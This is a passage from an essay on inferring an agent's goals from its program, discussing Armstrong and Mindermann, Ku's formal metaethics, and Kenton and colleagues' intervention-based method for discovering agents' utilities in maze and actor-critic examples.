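- In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below a half.

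Anyone who can read the algorithm can apparently tell which Alice they are dealing with. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, provided the names in the program mean what they seem to mean.

To see why that condition matters, take the Alice who judges by Bob's behaviour, and rename her estimate from "chance that Alice wins" to "chance that Bob wins". The calculation is the same, but now she calls when she thinks Bob will probably lose, so she must want the money. We could try to check the name by comparing the estimate with the results of many hands. If it is usually high when Alice wins, the original name fits. If it is usually low when she wins, either the new name is right, or the original name is right and Alice is a terrible judge of people. The second possibility pairs the opposite reward with a bad planner, so the same problem reappears inside the program.

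### Three levels of access

Armstrong later distinguished three kinds of knowledge about an agent:

- *Black-box* knowledge covers its behaviour in every situation.
- *White-box* knowledge also covers its algorithm, but without any labels for the parts.
- *Structured white-box* knowledge adds the labels, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

Complete access to one level gives complete knowledge of that level but doesn't determine the level above it, because many algorithms produce the same behaviour and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm. In Armstrong's example, observations feed into a beliefs module and a preferences module, and both of these feed into an action selector. If someone erases the labels, "beliefs" and "preferences" can swap places without changing any connections. One can also redraw the boundaries so that the action selector contains almost the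 whole program and the other two modules only pass information along, which again gives the planner that ignores the reward.

One reader replied that some labels are more useful than others. When two hockey teams change ends, each team starts shooting at the other net. If a description separates what a team wants from how it plays, only the part about wants has to change. Armstrong answered that the division that makes a program shortest may not be the one between preferences and everything else, and that people find it easy to separate out preferences because they already have a theory of mind. For a maze planner, the reader's argument is stronger. When the cheese spoils, a programmer who has kept the rewards separate changes one number, so the labels are useful because of the program's structure as well as human habits of thought. It is an open question whether any division of a brain is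 as convenient.

Armstrong suggests adding more assumptions about what preferences are like, for instance that they change much more slowly than beliefs. This would stop the two labels from being swapped in many agents, but it can give the wrong answer. In a maze where the corridors never move and the food often spoils, the map stays constant while the reward list keeps changing, so the rule would label the map as the agent's preferences.

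For people, we can add many more assumptions, such as that a red face and shouting mean anger, or that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany personal crises. Armstrong hopes that a few such assumptions will be enough for an algorithm to work out the rest, but thinks that preferences, beliefs and biases may be too entangled for that. Another reader proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of, because many biases affect only one of them. This could reduce the number of assumptions needed, but it still assumes that whatever actions and approval have in common is a preference.

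Byrnes doubted that an agent must have a part that can be labelled as its utility. Its preferences might be a function of many variables in its program, and perhaps only the people studying the agent would ever calculate that function. In the same way, a car's fuel consumption per mile depends on its engine, weight and tyres but isn't one of its parts. Byrnes also imagined a program that calculates something matching its preferences and immediately deletes the result. The control test excludes that variable, because changing it would have no effect. The test can't resolve the larger doubt about whether such a part has to exist. That doubt fits the CoinRun agent well, because the agent reliably goes right but has no known part that represents going right as its goal.

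### Ku's proposal

June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* proposes a way to infer values from a brain, including a rule for choosing the labels. The proposal assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the brain. Ku would then search for the decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal processes, best compresses its behaviour and interprets it as charitably as possible.

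According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a decision algorithm matches the brain only if there is a translation from brain states to the algorithm's states. Letting the brain run and then translating the result must lead to the same decision as translating first and then running the algorithm. Charity requires coherent beliefs and choices that serve the utilities. Ku also wants the algorithm to be ambitious, explaining as much as possible.

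These criteria exclude most of the pairs in the left-turning agent's table. A utility of zero explains nothing about the choices, so it isn't ambitious. The pairs in which the agent always does what it hates are as uncharitable as possible. "Wants to turn left" is harder to exclude, because under that description the agent always gets what it wants. But if the agent is a planner, the description leaves its map and list of rewards unexplained.

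Ku's criteria are for brains, so applying them to the maze is an extrapolation, but they give fairly clear results for some agents. For a planner, which stores its map and its rewards separately, they favour the reward as the utility. The same list of rewards explains the planner's choices before and after any rerouting. If its utility were instead the value of each room, its wants would change every time a builder moved a wall, and we would need an extra rule to explain how.

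With less time, the planner might look only one step ahead and use a stored estimate for everything after that, as a chess engine uses its evaluation function. Treating the estimate as a belief about later rewards explains the planner's choices however far it looks, so the criteria still favour the reward as the utility. If a programmer deletes the rewards, only the estimate is left to explain the choices, so the criteria favour the estimate instead.

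Charity and ambition conflict for an agent with cached values that keeps turning left after tasting the spoiled cheese. If its stored 8.1 is a utility, every choice is rational, but the utility falls a little on later runs and the agent's wants can't explain why. If the 8.1 is a belief about future reward, the fall makes sense, but the agent's beliefs are inconsistent, because it has learned that the cheese is bad and still expects a good result from going to it. Charity favours treating the value as the utility and ambition favours the reward, so the choice depends on how much weight each gets.

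Critics of the proposal have asked for whom a decision algorithm is the best explanation, since a being that could predict every particle in a brain would not need to mention beliefs or wants. Ku replies that a physical state is a desire if it plays the right role, whether or not such a being would find it useful to call it one. A related objection uses a thermostat, in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. Without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, nobody can tell what the thermostat does to the room. Ku answers that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a brain refers to outside things by reasoning about what causes those states. On this view, a maze agent that merely attaches a 10 to a sensor reading has a utility for that reading. To want the cheese, it would have to model what causes the reading.

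Ku proposes working out what a person would come to value by following their own higher-order standards for deciding what to value, without distortion from noise, bias or mere association. Their present utility function is therefore not the final answer. A reader objected that what is bias for one person may be taste for another. Ku counts a change in values as a distortion if it doesn't come from satisfying those higher-order standards. The values a person would reach this way may not correspond to anything now stored in the brain, even if the brain's present utility function does.

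### Finding goals by intervention

Ku's search would be impossible in practice. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a more concrete procedure, in which researchers change how one thing affects another and see whether the agent adapts. Its example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. The mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, and the mouse learns this, it heads left.

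To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues cut the link between position and cheese, so that where the mouse ends up doesn't affect whether it eats. Then they change how often it slips. A mouse that wants only cheese no longer adapts to the slipping, which shows that it valued its position only as a way to get cheese. It still adapts to changes in how it gets cheese, even when nothing further depends on the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies an agent's decisions and utilities, under several assumptions. The most demanding is that the agent always makes the best possible choice once it knows about each change.

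The result depends on which variables the researchers include in their model. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, someone draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what the thermometer is like, which determines whether its readings are correct. The correctness of the readings is the utility if the model includes all three variables, but the thermometer becomes the utility if the researchers leave out correctness. Similarly, if researchers left the cheese out of their model of the maze, they would find that the agent wanted to be in the Left passage.

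Even a complete list of variables can allow several answers. Kenton and colleagues analyse a simple actor-critic system as two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's value estimate for the action it picks, because it simply follows the critic's advice. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its estimate, measured by

−(reward − estimate)²

Viewed in less detail, the same system is a single agent that tries to influence the reward. Value, accuracy and reward can each be a utility in the same small program, depending on where we draw the agent's boundary.

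The answer also depends on how long the agent has to learn. Kenton and colleagues' procedure lets an agent learn about each change over many trials before its choice is recorded. An agent with cached values adapts to the reward in that time, so the procedure identifies the reward as its utility. If its learning stops before then, it never adapts. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy of this kind generally isn't an agent by their definition, although the training process that produced it is. For CoinRun, this would make the coin the goal of the training process, even though the trained policy usually ignores it.

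### The argument for a privileged component

Someone who thinks that the program does settle the question can argue as follows:

1. Anyone with the whole program can change one part at a time and find out which parts depend on which.
2. In some agents, these experiments single out one part that determines the choices and that stays the same when the agent learns new facts about what leads to what.
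3. A part that plays this role is the agent's utility.

The first premise is correct, and it answers much of the worry about behaviour. Wiewiora's two learners make identical choices throughout training, but a programmer can tell them apart by changing the potentials halfway through. This immediately changes the shaped learner's rewards and may change its choices. The other learner used the potentials only to set its starting values, so the change has no effect on it. Similarly, in an ordinary planner, lowering the reward for the cheese lowers the value of the Left passage, but overwriting that value does not change the reward.

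The second premise holds for planners, and for chess engines with terminal scores if their search can reach the end of the game. It also holds for an agent with a successor representation if its list contains only rewards, though the experiments identify each room's total reward better than the separate weights behind it. The one-step agent with shaped rewards is harder to classify. Its −4.86 for turning right drives its choice, and rerouting the corridors doesn't change it, so it is a utility if the researchers model only the agent. If they also model the designer, it is a stored prediction, because it depends on what the designer knew about the corridors.

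The third premise, a rule about what counts as a goal, isn't in the code. The planner's program reads numbers from two tables, multiplies them and adds up the results. A programmer could label one of the tables "utility", but the program would run the same way if the label were "beliefs". A researcher can learn from experiments on the program which parts affect which, but no experiment can establish that a part with a particular role should be called the utility.

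A defender can reply that this is true of almost any word for a part of something. No organ in the body contains a rule about what counts as a heart. We call something a heart if it pumps blood, and then anatomy settles which organ it is. Ku's view of desires has the same form. This is a good reply, so the missing rule doesn't make the answer arbitrary. But it works for hearts because the same organ squeezes the blood and sets the rhythm. If two organs divided those jobs, anatomists could know everything about both and still disagree about which was the heart.

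In a planner that stores its rewards and uses them to evaluate possible futures, the reward function does everything a utility does. Researchers who favour different rules for identifying an agent's goal will all choose the reward function, so for this agent, knowing the whole algorithm is enough in practice to settle which part is the utility.

An agent's cached values determine its next action, and external reward determines how those values change. Two researchers can therefore agree on every line of the program and still disagree about what the agent wants. A policy that has stopped learning may have no separate part that either researcher could identify as its goal. Similarly, a complete map of a salt-deprived rat's brain would show where its conflicting evaluations of salt came from, but a researcher would still need a reason to say that one of them was what the rat wanted.
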